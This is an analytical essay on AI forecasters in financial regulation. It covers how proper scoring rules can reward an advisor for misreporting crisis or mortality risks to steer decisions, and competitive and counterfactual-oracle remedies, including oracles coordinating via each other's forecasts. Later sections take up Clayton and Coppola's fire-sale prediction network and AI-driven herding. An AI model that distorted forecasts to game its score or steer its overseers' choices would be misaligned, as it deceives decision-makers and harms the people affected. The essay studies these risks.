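A proper scoring rule grades probability forecasts so that a forecaster expects its best score from reporting the probability it believes. Squared error is the most common example. A forecaster that believes the risk is 40% and announces p expects an error of (p − 0.4)² + 0.24. Announcing 40% gives 0.24, while announcing 30% or 50% gives 0.25. The log score, another example, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Its best value is zero, and it is minus infinity if the forecaster ruled out an event that then happens.

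Developers already train language models with proper scoring rules. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of one open model trained under five of these rules. Training on squared error produced the best squared error, and training on the log score produced the best log score and the best calibration. The choice of rule can therefore matter even when every rule rewards honesty and the forecasts don't affect the outcomes.

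According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), honest forecasting is the best strategy only if neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event, an assumption that the computer scientist John McCarthy stated in 1956. A crisis advisor that people listen to can influence the event, so it violates this assumption.

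### When the best score goes to a false forecast

With the response 0.40 − 0.5p, the forecast with the lowest expected error was 32.5%, although the risk that follows it is only 23.75%. To see where the gap comes from, write r for the risk that follows an announcement of p, and r′ for the slope of the response. The expected squared error is p² − 2pr + r, and it is lowest where

p − r = r′ × (p − 0.5)

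The left side is the amount by which the forecast overstates the risk. The right side is −0.5 × −0.175 = 0.0875, so an advisor that minimised its expected error would overstate the risk by 8.75 percentage points.

The equation also shows that honesty would be unusual, because both sides are zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or is exactly 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved something similar for every scoring rule under which honesty would be the only best report if forecasts had no influence. For any such rule, some responses have a single self-consistent forecast that scores worse than another forecast. If the response is smooth and otherwise random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at an extreme, such as 0% or 100%.

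They also limited how large the error can be. Under squared error, the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event is wrong by at most

L × |p − 0.5|

where L is the steepest slope of the response. The running example reaches this limit exactly. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear responses, the best-scoring forecasts missed the resulting probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

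In the running example, steering towards a more predictable outcome helps the policymaker a little, because it makes crises rarer. The result is much worse for the earlier bank-run function, whose self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%.

| Announced risk of a run | Runs among 100 banks | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8 | 0.078 |
| 10% (honest) | 10 | 0.090 |
| 60% (honest) | 60 | 0.240 |
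| 90% (honest) | 90 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95 | 0.054 |

The advisor scores best by announcing that a run is certain, and about 95 of the 100 banks then suffer one. The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same error because the outcomes are equally predictable. Switching to the log score lowers the best forecast to about 97%, but a run still follows about 94% of the time.

### A partial fix for yes-or-no events

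Scoring rules can make the dishonesty as small as the designer likes if the event has only two outcomes and the strength of the response has a known limit. Oesterheld and colleagues used rules whose stakes grow exponentially with the forecast. If the risk is r, one such rule gives an expected score of

e^(Kp) × (1/K + r − p)

where higher scores are better and K is a number the designer chooses. The best forecast now satisfies p − r = r′/K. With a slope of −0.5 and K set to 50, the advisor announces 26%, and the risk is 27%.

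The drawback is that the same small mistake is penalized far more at some probabilities than at others. With K at 50, the penalty for a small misreport is about 150 times as large when the risk is 40% as when it is 30%, and about 22,000 times as large as when it is 20%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the penalty varies in a similar way under every rule with this kind of accuracy. They warn that a model trained under such a rule could become much worse at forecasting at probabilities where the penalty is small.

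Such a rule still favours some self-consistent forecasts over others. The one above gives higher scores to high forecasts, so it would favour 90% over 10% in the bank-run example. A mirror-image rule would favour 10%, but by choosing it the designer would add a preference for fewer runs to what was meant to be a test of accuracy.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. When the forecaster's influence is small, the smallest error a designer can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence. A crisis advisor could easily face three outcomes, such as no crisis, a crisis at a few banks and a crisis throughout the system. Scoring each outcome as a separate yes-or-no question doesn't help, because the sum of the three scores is itself a proper scoring rule.

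### Forecasts for each possible action

An advisor can avoid some of this trouble by stating the risk both with and without action. Boeken and colleagues proved that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action. This condition fails if depositors react to the report itself. Even if they never hear of the report, scoring creates another problem, because only the forecast for the choice that was made can be checked against the outcome.

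The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed this in 2010 with a simple example. A decision-maker wants an event to happen and can choose between two actions. The event has a 50% chance under one and a 25% chance under the other. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the decision-maker chooses the 50% action, and the forecaster's expected log score is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.69

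If the forecaster instead gives the better action only a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses the other one, and the expected score improves to

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56

The forecaster is not penalized for the false 20%, because nobody takes that action. Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem is general. If a decision-maker relies on one forecaster and always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that this action is the best one.

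In the running example, a capital requirement costs 4% of a year's income and would save only 3%, so it is not worth adopting. But the advisor's expected squared error is 0.24 if the regulator does nothing and 0.09 if it acts. The advisor can get the lower error by announcing a 60% risk of crisis without the requirement and a 10% risk with it. The requirement then appears to save 5%, so the regulator adopts it. About 10% of such countries have a crisis, as forecast, so the advisor's record looks perfect.

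*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a case where the same incentive leads to deaths. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the model gives a single figure, it scores best by reporting exactly 70%, which is just low enough to prevent the extra care. If it gives one figure for each option, it scores best by reporting 90% without extra care and more than 90% with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and 90% of these patients die. The model scores well because outcomes are easier to predict when the risk of death is 90% than when it is 20%.

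### Making two advisors compete

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and pay each one the difference between its own score and the average score of the others. With two forecasters, the payment is

own score − other forecaster's score

Steering the decision-maker towards a more predictable action no longer helps, because it makes the task easier for both forecasters. One can gain only by being more accurate than the other about the action the decision-maker takes.

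Suppose two advisors both exaggerate the no-action risk as 60%, so the regulator adopts the requirement costing 4%. Both correctly forecast the 10% risk that follows, so each receives zero. Now suppose one switches to the honest forecast of 40%. In the version of the scheme that Hudson analyses first, the decision-maker uses only the most favourable forecast for each action, so the regulator takes 40% as the risk of doing nothing and does not adopt the requirement. The honest advisor's expected error is 0.24 and the other's is 0.28, so the honest advisor receives 0.04 on average. Since the payments add up to zero, the two advisors cannot both profit from an agreement to exaggerate.

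Hudson proved that in every equilibrium of this scheme, the decision-maker takes the action it would choose if it knew the true probabilities. With two forecasters, it can also average their forecasts, as long as its preferences meet a standard consistency condition. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only competitive payments of this kind can produce the result, and Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. A regulator could also use the scheme to search a thousand policies in about ten comparisons, by repeatedly asking which half of the remaining policies contains the best one.

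Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A decision-maker with randomly generated preferences chose actions using a model's forecasts. Under ordinary scoring, the model became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but its average accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results then stopped improving, but they kept improving under competitive scoring. Competition also removed manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned. When the competing forecasts differed slightly, it removed this behaviour faster and more completely than training that only took away the incentive to manipulate.

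The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which is a large assumption for financial crises. In the experiments, the competing forecasts came from the same model, with random parts of the network switched off to make them differ. Two advisors trained by different companies would differ much more, and Hudson lists this as a problem for future work. Two copies of one advisor would come closer to meeting the assumption, but they would share the same mistakes. If both wrongly believed that a capital requirement was useless, neither could gain by correcting the other.

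Another approach needs only one forecaster. The incentive to steer comes from the part of the squared error that measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Boeken and colleagues estimate that part from the outcomes and subtract it, leaving only the forecast's inaccuracy. In the running example, the expected penalty would be zero for the honest forecast of 26.7% and about 0.008 for 32.5%. The method needs at least two comparable outcomes under every action taken. More outcomes reduce the noise in the score but do not change the incentive. The method would suit forecasts for hundreds of similar banks better than forecasts of national crises. All three honest forecasts in the bank-run example would have an expected penalty of zero, so the method would not favour 10% over 90%.

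### Scoring only forecasts that nobody saw

A more drastic remedy is to reward the advisor only when its forecast could not have affected anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle", an AI system that answers questions and whose answers each have a small, random chance of being hidden from people. If an answer is hidden, an automatic system scores it against the outcome. If people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever happens. The system therefore gets its best expected reward by predicting what will happen if nobody sees its answer.

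One experiment trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast was hidden, each company earned a fixed amount. If it was public, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones, because it predicted what each company would earn if nobody saw the forecast.

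Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, since its reader knows that someone has read it. This objection is strong for a finance ministry deciding how much to set aside for rescues, but weaker for a regulator deciding whether to act, who needs to know the 40% risk without action and hopes to reduce it by acting. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes a similar point, that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them.

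Like the randomised trial described earlier, this design would harm people, and it measures the risk of a crisis without action only if regulators who see no forecast do nothing. It also produces little data. If a central bank had hidden one forecast in ten, the roughly 90 red-zone episodes since 1950 would have yielded about nine scores.

The design also fails if someone responds to a hidden answer by asking another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the first oracle may expect this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describe how this could happen without anyone breaking the rules. If two institutions each have a counterfactual oracle, each oracle can assume that its own forecast is hidden but that people will read the other's. Each then predicts the response to the other's forecast, so they can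 settle only on self-consistent forecasts. A central bank and the IMF could recreate the feedback even if both had removed it from their own systems.

### Whether ordinary training creates the incentive

A sceptic can reply that developers do not normally train forecasters to influence events. If a model learns from crises between 1950 and 2016, its forecasts cannot affect whether those crises happened, so training cannot reward it for influence. Honest reporting and score-maximising would earn the same reward on such data. Rubi and Johannes think there is some reason to expect training to produce honesty, because it is simpler. Both policies require the model to estimate the probability of a crisis, but maximising the score also requires it to work out what to announce instead of that estimate.

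Retraining on new outcomes doesn't necessarily create the incentive either, because each round only fits the model to events that have already happened. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such methods lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or nearly so.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a system on a fixed set of data, with a strict requirement that the consequences of its forecasts never affect its training. They argue that the system could then predict the effects of its own answers without having a stake in those effects. Their proof that training would rarely produce a dangerous system depends on assumptions about the training, and it doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse.

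Even a forecaster with no such stake may have several forecasts available, each of which would come true if issued. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) acknowledges that the forecaster would in effect be free to choose among them. Heitzig would remove this choice by making the forecaster report a range fixed by a mathematical rule. In simple cases, the range runs from the risk with no forecast to the self-consistent forecast that repeated correction would reach. In the bank-run example, if the risk with no forecast were 20%, the report would be "10% to 20%". If it were 70%, the report would be "70% to 90%", which could still frighten depositors. A variant that includes every self-consistent forecast would give "10% to 90%", which would be of little use to a regulator.

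Hudson lists four ways in which the incentive to steer could arise without anyone intending it:

1. The model may search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score.
2. Competition between models may favour those that happen to steer, even if no model learned to do so in training.
3. A model trained only on the past may behave differently once its forecasts have influence, since nothing in its training data showed what to do then.
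4. Developers may come to build powerful models by methods other than the gradual error correction used today.

Competition between advisors would have little effect on forecasts of national crises because there are so few outcomes to compare. Suppose a central bank compares an advisor that announces the honest 26.7% with one that announces 32.5%. Their expected errors are 0.196 and 0.189, and the central bank would need more than 5,000 episodes from each to tell them apart reliably. With bank runs, an advisor that announced a run as certain would have an expected error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest one, and about 340 forecasts from each would reveal the difference. A vendor selling forecasts for individual banks could collect that many, so selection by track record is a more realistic danger with bank runs.

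The evidence that trained models steer outcomes comes from toy settings. In Hudson's experiments, the training procedure deliberately accounted for how each forecast would change the decision. The results show what a model learns when it has an incentive to steer, but not how often ordinary training creates that incentive. Hudson calls for tests with real-world data, and neither Hudson nor Oesterheld and colleagues report a forecaster in actual use that learned to steer outcomes.

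Such behaviour would be hard to recognise in a crisis advisor. Detecting that an advisor announced 32.5% when the risk was 23.75% would take about 95 episodes, more than the whole historical record contains. Extreme forecasts would also be weak evidence, because training a language model for too long on outcomes can push its forecasts towards 0% or 100% even when it has no influence over events, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025).

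### Rewarding the advisor for preventing crises

Policymakers could instead reward the advisor for the result they want. The simplest version would take away a point whenever a crisis occurred within three years of the advisor's report. The advisor would then have no reason to favour predictable bank runs, but it would have other bad incentives.

The advisor might restrict useful credit. Suppose that in normal times, strict limits on borrowing would lower the three-year risk of a crisis from 7% to 5% and cost 1% of a year's income (the 5% and the cost are invented). In a hundred countries, the limits would prevent two crises. If each crisis costs 10% of a year's income, as in the running example, the benefit is a fifth of the cost. The advisor would recommend the limits anyway, because its score doesn't include the losses to families who could not get a mortgage or firms that could not expand.

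The advisor might also shift risk to places the score doesn't cover. Suppose a capital requirement cuts the risk of a banking crisis from 40% to 10%, but pushes lending into investment funds that the official definition of a crisis leaves out. If this raises the risk of an equally damaging collapse among the funds from 5% to 25%, the expected number of disasters in a hundred countries falls by 10, from 45 to 35, but the score would show a fall of 30. A policy that delayed a crisis until the fourth year would also score as well as one that prevented it.

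The advisor would also have a reason to overstate danger. If the capital requirement costs 4% of a year's income, a regulator that weighs costs against benefits will adopt it only if the no-action risk appears to exceed 50%. An advisor rewarded for prevention could announce 55%, and once the regulator acted, the outcome would not show whether that figure was right. The incentive to exaggerate would be even stronger if the policymaker counted prevented crises by subtracting the actual number from the advisor's own no-action forecast. Across a hundred countries, an advisor that falsely forecast 80% instead of an honest 40% would be credited with preventing 70 crises rather than 30.

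Including the cost of the policy in the reward would solve part of this problem. Boeken and colleagues describe a score that gives the forecaster the same gain or loss as the decision-maker. If a crisis costs 10% of a year's income and the capital requirement costs 4%, the expected loss is 5% with the requirement and 4% without it. An advisor that exaggerated the danger to get the requirement adopted would share the extra loss. If the requirement costs only 1%, the expected loss is 2% with it and 4% without it, and the advisor does best when the regulator adopts it.

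This score rewards any forecast that leads to the right action, even an inaccurate one. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a bonus for accuracy, which has to be smaller than the difference between the best action and the alternatives. Here that difference is 2% of a year's income. With a larger bonus, the advisor could gain by steering the regulator towards a more predictable outcome. The bonus can reward honesty about the 10% risk with the requirement in place, but not about the 40% risk without it, because nobody observes what would have happened in that case.

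Rewarding the advisor according to the policymaker's gains also requires someone to write down everything the policymaker values. Hudson points out that this is often difficult, and that the method can fail if events change what the policymaker wants or can report. The advisor could still score well by shifting risk to places the score leaves out, such as unmonitored funds. Bengio and colleagues warn that training AI systems on the consequences of their outputs may give the systems goals their designers never specified. They would keep the forecaster separate and confine any pursuit of goals to explicit code that people can inspect.

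### Who sets the trade-off

Whoever sets the assumed cost of a crisis determines whether the advisor should recommend the strict borrowing limits in the example above. The limits cost 1% of a year's income and lower the risk of a crisis by two percentage points, so they are worthwhile only if a crisis costs more than 50% of a year's income. The advisor should reject them at the invented figure of 10% and recommend them at the 150% that Greenwood and colleagues assumed.

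That choice is partly a moral one, because an average loss of income doesn't show who bears it. Borrowing limits fall most heavily on people who need to borrow, such as first-time buyers, while a crisis also harms workers and savers who took no part in the boom. Economists can estimate these losses, but they cannot settle how much one family's delayed mortgage should count relative to someone else's lost job.

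If the company that builds the advisor decides how to weigh safety against credit, that choice may be hidden in the advisor's training, where voters and officials cannot see it. A regulator whom the public blames for crises but not for loans that banks never made has reason to put too much weight on prevention, and banks have the opposite bias. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that forecasts that shape events create new responsibilities for developers, organisations that use the forecasts, regulators and policymakers. They do not show how to divide those responsibilities in finance. An elected legislature has the best claim to set the balance between safety and credit, at least in broad terms.

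A regulator could publish that balance as a figure for the cost of a crisis and a list of the other harms it intends to count. The advisor would report the risk and the expected cost of each policy, and officials would use the published figures to choose among the policies. They could revise the figures after an election, or when better estimates appeared, without retraining the advisor. Outsiders could check whether a decision followed from the forecasts, even if they could not check the forecasts themselves.

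## Using predictions to target intervention

An advisor could show officials where to act by predicting which assets investors will have to sell if markets come under strain. It could do this without estimating the chance of a crisis. In *Financial Regulation and AI*, Clayton and Coppola (2025) argue that such predictions help a regulator even when investors anticipate how it will use them. They revised the argument and its evidence in *The Optimal Use of AI in Financial Regulation* (2026). Their argument is the best reply so far to the view that feedback makes prediction useless.

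In the running example, targeting can make a capital requirement worthwhile even if the advisor's 40% forecast doesn't improve. A requirement for every bank is not worth adopting if it costs 4% of a year's income, because it saves only 3%. But suppose the advisor identifies the few lenders that cause most of the danger, and a requirement for those lenders alone cuts the risk of a crisis from 40% to 20%. If that requirement costs 1% of a year's income, it is worth adopting, because it saves 2%.

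### A market in three periods

Clayton and Coppola's model has three periods. In the first, banks, funds and other intermediaries choose which assets to hold. In the second, some of them must raise cash, perhaps because lenders will not renew their loans, so they sell assets early. The buyers have less use for these assets than the intermediaries do, and the price they pay falls as they buy more. In the third, the assets the intermediaries kept pay out.

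Each intermediary takes the market price as given, but their combined sales lower the price they all receive. The regulator can limit the damage by taxing sales in the middle period. It returns the revenue in amounts that do not depend on what any one intermediary sells, so the tax discourages selling without making intermediaries poorer as a group. The regulator does not know how much they will need to sell, but before setting the tax, it chooses a predictive model that gives it an imperfect signal.

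For a single asset, and if uncertainty about sales is unrelated to uncertainty about the tax, the best tax is

tax = (effect on price × predicted sales) / cost

The effect on price is how much one point of tax raises the fire-sale price. Predicted sales are what intermediaries would sell without the tax. The cost is the rate at which each further point of tax becomes more expensive, since it stops intermediaries from selling what they would most like to sell. Only predicted sales need a forecast. The regulator must learn the effect and the cost from other sources, such as past interventions or economic theory.

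Suppose, using invented figures, that forced sales in each of two markets, A and B, are equally likely to be £20 billion or £60 billion. Each point of tax raises the price by 0.5% in market A but by only 0.1% in market B. In both, a tax of t points costs £50 million × t², so each point costs £100 million more than the one before. If sales in market A will be £60 billion, each point of tax is worth £300 million to the sellers, and the best tax is 3 points, which gains them £900 million and costs £450 million. If sales will be £20 billion, the best tax is 1 point and the net gain is £50 million.

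| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Best tax without a forecast | 2 points | 0.4 points |
| Average gain without a forecast | £200 million | £8 million |
| Best tax with a perfect forecast | 1 or 3 points | 0.2 or 0.6 points |
| Average gain with a perfect forecast | £250 million | £10 million |
| Value of the forecast | £50 million | £2 million |

The two forecasts are equally accurate, but the one for market A is worth 25 times as much. The tax there moves the price five times as far, so the regulator acts five times as strongly, and each point of tax also does five times as much good. Clayton and Coppola therefore call prediction and causal knowledge complementary. Forecasts are most valuable to a regulator in markets where it already knows that acting works.

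Much of the sellers' gain in this example comes from the buyers, who pay more for the same assets. Clayton and Coppola assume the regulator gives the buyers no weight. They point out that a payment to the buyers in the first period could leave both sides better off, but real regulators have no obvious way to arrange one. A regulator that cared equally about both sides would see a smaller benefit from the tax, and so from the forecast.

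### Predicting who will sell

Clayton and Coppola tested whether such forecasts are possible by training a graph transformer on records of investors' holdings. The network treats investors and assets as points, with a line joining each investor to every asset it holds. It starts with a basic description of each point, such as a fund's size and type or a bond's currency and coupon. It then updates each investor's description using the assets it holds, and each asset's description using the investors that hold it. After three rounds, two bonds from unrelated companies can have similar descriptions because the same kinds of fund own them, and those funds may have to sell at the same time.

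The researchers trained the network to fill in positions they had hidden and to predict how each investor would change its holdings over the next quarter. None of its parameters is specific to one fund or bond, so it can make predictions about new ones without retraining.

In the 2025 version, the network's estimates of hidden positions had a correlation of more than 0.90 with the true values. For future trades, the correlation was just under 0.30. The network did about as well on actively managed funds alone, so it was not just predicting the routine trades of index funds. Its training data ran from 2005 through the third quarter of 2019, yet it also predicted trading during the crash of early 2020 with good accuracy. The 2020 crash is a cleaner test than earlier periods of stress, because the training data could include quarters just before or after those periods.

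The 2026 version covers non-bank intermediaries with nearly $40 trillion of wealth. Clayton and Coppola report that it forecasts trading much better than existing methods, including in crises. It also has more than ten times the explanatory power of traditional approaches for differences in returns across assets during episodes of stress. It made informative estimates even for entire asset classes that they withheld from the training data.

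These results are impressive for a hard problem, but the forecasts leave most trading unexplained. A correlation of 0.30 means that they account for about 9% of the variation in trades. In the two-market example, a forecast's value is proportional to the share of the variation in sales that it explains, so a forecast of that quality would be worth £4.5 million in market A instead of £50 million. Forecasts for a whole market could be better, since errors about individual funds partly cancel out. A tenfold improvement over traditional measures could also leave most of the variation in returns unexplained. If those measures explained 2% of it, ten times as much would be 20%.

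The 2025 version also predicts something slightly different from what the tax formula needs. It predicts each investor's trade relative to the average trade in the same asset that quarter. If nearly all funds cut their holdings of a bond by about 10%, this measure mostly captures the small differences between them, but the bond's price depends on total selling. The 2026 finding about returns is more relevant because returns in a crash reflect total selling.

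In *Financial Regulation and AI*, a summary for a Stanford seminar, Coppola (2026) writes that the best policy depends on the pattern of forced selling "in the absence of policy intervention". This is a no-action forecast, and once officials act, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve bought government bonds on a huge scale and announced support for company bonds, both in the same quarter of the holdings data. The trades that the network predicted so well therefore include investors' reactions to the rescue. The problem is less severe here than for national crises, because funds trade every quarter and regulators leave most markets alone most of the time.

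The network predicts who will sell what over the next three months, in calm quarters as well as bad ones, but not whether a crisis will come. The red zone could give a regulator a reason to prepare years ahead, and the network could help the regulator decide where to act once the selling started.

### How investors respond

In Clayton and Coppola's model, intermediaries know how the regulator will behave and choose their portfolios accordingly. An expected tax on selling an asset makes the asset less attractive. But the tax also supports the asset's price, which makes the asset more attractive because a fund that has to sell loses less. This second effect is a form of moral hazard.

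Suppose a fund that buys £100 of bonds in market A expects to sell £5 of them in the mild case and £15 in the severe one. Without a forecast, the regulator sets a tax of 2 points in both cases, and the fund expects to pay 20p. With a perfect forecast, the tax is 1 point in the mild case and 3 in the severe one, so the fund expects to pay 25p, because it sells most when the tax is highest. The higher sale price offsets half of the tax in each case. Better prediction therefore raises the net cost of holding the bonds from 10p to 12.5p, and the fund should hold slightly fewer of them.

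A fund outside the regulator's reach pays no tax but benefits from the higher price. Better prediction raises its expected benefit from 10p to 12.5p, so it should buy more of the same bonds. Clayton and Coppola accept that moral hazard can be especially strong when the regulator cannot tax every holder. Whether the policy makes the system safer then depends on how much of the market is outside the rules.

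Investors may also shift risk "to a corner of the financial system that remains more invisible to the ...", Coppola says in the SIEPR article. The formal model captures only part of this. Its regulator can discourage hard-to-assess assets by taxing them in the first period, but the list of assets is fixed, so nobody can invent a new one to avoid scrutiny.

Real rescues look more like subsidies than taxes. Central banks lend against assets that nobody else will accept, and governments guarantee debts. In Clayton and Coppola's model, paying intermediaries to keep an asset has the same effect on forced sales as taxing those who sell it, but it adds to moral hazard because it makes the asset more profitable to own. Clayton and Coppola find that a purely predictive model does not worsen this added moral hazard, because the regulator pays more at some times and less at others but the same amount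 on average. In market A, the subsidy would be 2 points every time without a forecast, and 1 or 3 points with one, averaging 2.

This result relies on the model's simple form, in which the best intervention rises in direct proportion to predicted sales. If a regulator would intervene only when it had a forecast, forecasting would raise the average subsidy from zero and give investors a new reason to buy the assets the regulator supports.

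### The case against

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, are much less hopeful. They argue that financial crises are rare and often unique, and that AI loses its advantages as events become rarer and the rules change. They also doubt that officials can state their objectives in advance. They expect the financial system to react to attempts to control it, with private AI responding faster than the authorities can.

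Clayton and Coppola handle the shortage of crises well by training their network on millions of ordinary trades. The 2020 result suggests that what it learns carries over to at least one crash with an unusual cause. But one crash is weak evidence, and the pandemic hit the same funds, holding the same kinds of assets, that had appeared in the training data a few months earlier. A crisis among lenders absent from the training data would be a harder test.

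They have no comparable answer on objectives. The regulator in their model always maximises the total payoff to intermediaries minus the cost of intervening. In September 2008, US officials let Lehman Brothers fail and rescued the insurer AIG the next day. Within three weeks, Congress had created a $700 billion rescue fund. Anyone training an advisor that August would have struggled to write an objective that explained both decisions, and could not have included the fund as a policy tool because it was not yet law.

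The model also leaves out speed, since the regulator sets the tax and intermediaries then respond once. If half of the £60 billion of sales in market A took place before the tax began, the tax could affect only the remaining £30 billion. The best tax would fall to 1.5 points and the gain to about £112 million, a quarter of what it would have been.

In November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that traders who depend on AI may all move together and unsettle markets, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). According to EconoTimes, he argued that traders using a few models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could then spread widely. He added that traders did not yet use generative AI much for autonomous trading. The Federal Reserve's report that month found that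 87% of the contacts it surveyed saw AI as a notable risk to the financial system. But Reuters links that figure to cyberattacks, complicated AI financing and a possible fall in AI profits, so it provides little evidence about herding.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has similar worries. In its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), vice-president Boris Vujčić described "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" as a source of operational risk. The same issue includes Weistroffer's study *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). The study concludes that institutions using the same technology can be exposed to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

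Suppose ten funds each have a 50% chance of needing to sell £8 billion of assets in market A. Total sales average £40 billion. If the funds decide independently, the standard deviation of the total is about £13 billion. If they all use the same model and make the same decision, sales are either zero or £80 billion, and the standard deviation is £40 billion. If the price falls in proportion to sales, expected losses from the fire sale are about 80% higher when the funds act together.

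Herding also makes a good forecast more valuable, because the best tax varies much more from case to case. With herding, a perfect forecast is worth £200 million instead of £20 million. But a network trained on years when funds made their own decisions would have little basis for predicting that they will all sell at once.

### Where the two sides disagree

Clayton and Coppola present their network as a complement to structural knowledge and do not expect it to reveal what a policy will do. This concedes much of the Lucas critique. Danielsson and Uthemann object mainly to relying on AI for rare decisions with unclear aims, which leaves room for using it on frequent, well-defined ones. That narrows the dispute to whether regulators, when they need to act, know well enough what effect acting will have.

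The two-market example shows how accurately regulators need to know a tax's effect. Suppose the regulator wrongly believes that the tax works as well in market B as in market A. Without a forecast, it sets a tax of 2 points in market B and loses £120 million on average. With a perfect forecast of sales, it sets a tax of 1 or 3 points and the average loss rises to £150 million, because it now sets the higher tax when there is most to lose.

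In general, if the true effect is b and the regulator believes it is B, its average gain is proportional to

B × (b − B/2) × (average of squared predicted sales)

A better forecast always increases the last term, so better forecasting helps if the true effect of acting is more than half of what the regulator believes and does harm if it is less. A regulator can therefore overestimate the effect by a fair margin and still benefit from prediction, which supports Clayton and Coppola's argument. But estimates of what crisis policies do are not very precise. The running example assumes that action lowers the risk of a crisis by 30 percentage points, while the BIS estimate described earlier was half that.

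How useful a prediction is for targeting intervention probably depends on the tool regulators would use. Central banks have lent to troubled banks many times and have some idea of what it achieves. They have bought government bonds during market stress less often, though in large amounts. Nobody has comparable experience of taxing investment funds for selling in a panic. A prediction of which banks will run short of cash next week is therefore useful now, but an equally good prediction about funds would not be useful until regulators understood how to help.

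### Choices for regulators

A regulator using such an advisor would have to decide what to publish. In Clayton and Coppola's model this hardly matters, because intermediaries learn the true state of the market before the regulator does and so learn nothing new from its signal. But real regulators see confidential holdings. If one announced that rival funds would soon have to sell £60 billion of bonds in market A, any holder of those bonds would try to sell first. A published forecast could also become an input to every fund's own AI and cause the herding that Barr described.

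If everything were secret, investors could not avoid the assets the regulator plans to tax, because they would not have even a rough idea of how it decides, and outsiders could not check the advisor's record. A sensible compromise would be to publish the rule for acting on forecasts in advance, keep forecasts about individual assets and firms confidential while they could still cause a run, and release them a year or two later so that researchers can check their accuracy.

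Another choice is how far to bind the regulator to a fixed rule. Clayton and Coppola mostly assume that the regulator has discretion and decides after seeing what investors hold, and they acknowledge that this creates a commitment problem. Before a crisis, the regulator wants untaxed funds to believe that it will not support the price of their bonds. But once £60 billion of sales are on the way, supporting the price is worth £450 million, so the regulator will support it, and the funds know this. Clayton and Coppola expect the problem to be worse when the regulator cannot control all portfolios in advance.

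A fixed rule could make the promise believable, but Danielsson and Uthemann's objections fully apply to it, because officials tend to rewrite rules during a crisis and investors look for ways around them. Regulators could fix the formula for ordinary cases and cap its result, for example at 3 points. Anything above the cap would need a vote by officials and a public explanation. Officials would still be tempted to rescue everyone, but the rescue would be visible and somewhat harder to carry out.

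Rules could also discourage firms from relying on the same models. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (July 2026) argues that each fund gains by adopting whichever model performs best, but none bears all the harm from the resulting uniformity. The paper recommends that regulators measure how closely funds' positions or forecast errors move together, using the model reviews they already carry out one fund at a time. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes stress tests for shared AI failures and extra capital requirements for firms whose models are highly correlated. Both proposals follow from theoretical models, but measuring similarity seems worth doing anyway because it is cheap and would show whether herding is increasing. A capital surcharge is riskier, since a firm could avoid it by switching to a worse model that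 differs from those of other firms.

Human approval is the hardest requirement to reconcile with speed. If AI agents speed up bank runs, as Barr fears, officials will have less time to act. A committee that needs two hours to approve a tax or an emergency loan may approve it after most of the selling is over. Officials could approve a range of responses ahead of time, such as taxes of up to 1 point or loans up to a set size against specified assets. The system would act at once within those limits, and a named official could stop it at any moment. Larger measures would still need officials' approval. Since the forecast can do harm when the assumed effect is wrong, the officials who set the limits should examine the evidence for that effect at least as closely as the accuracy of the predictions.

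Regulators could also improve that evidence while using the tax. When the formula gives a tax of 3 points, the regulator could randomly assign 2.5 points to some bonds and 3.5 to otherwise similar ones. The difference in their prices would help the regulator estimate the tax's effect. In market A, departing from the best tax by half a point costs only £12.5 million, compared with a gain of £450 million. Sellers would tend to switch towards the bonds with the lower tax, which would make the tax look more powerful than it is, and the regulator would have to allow for this. The experiment would still cost far less than withholding warnings from whole countries, and a single episode of selling could provide hundreds of comparisons.
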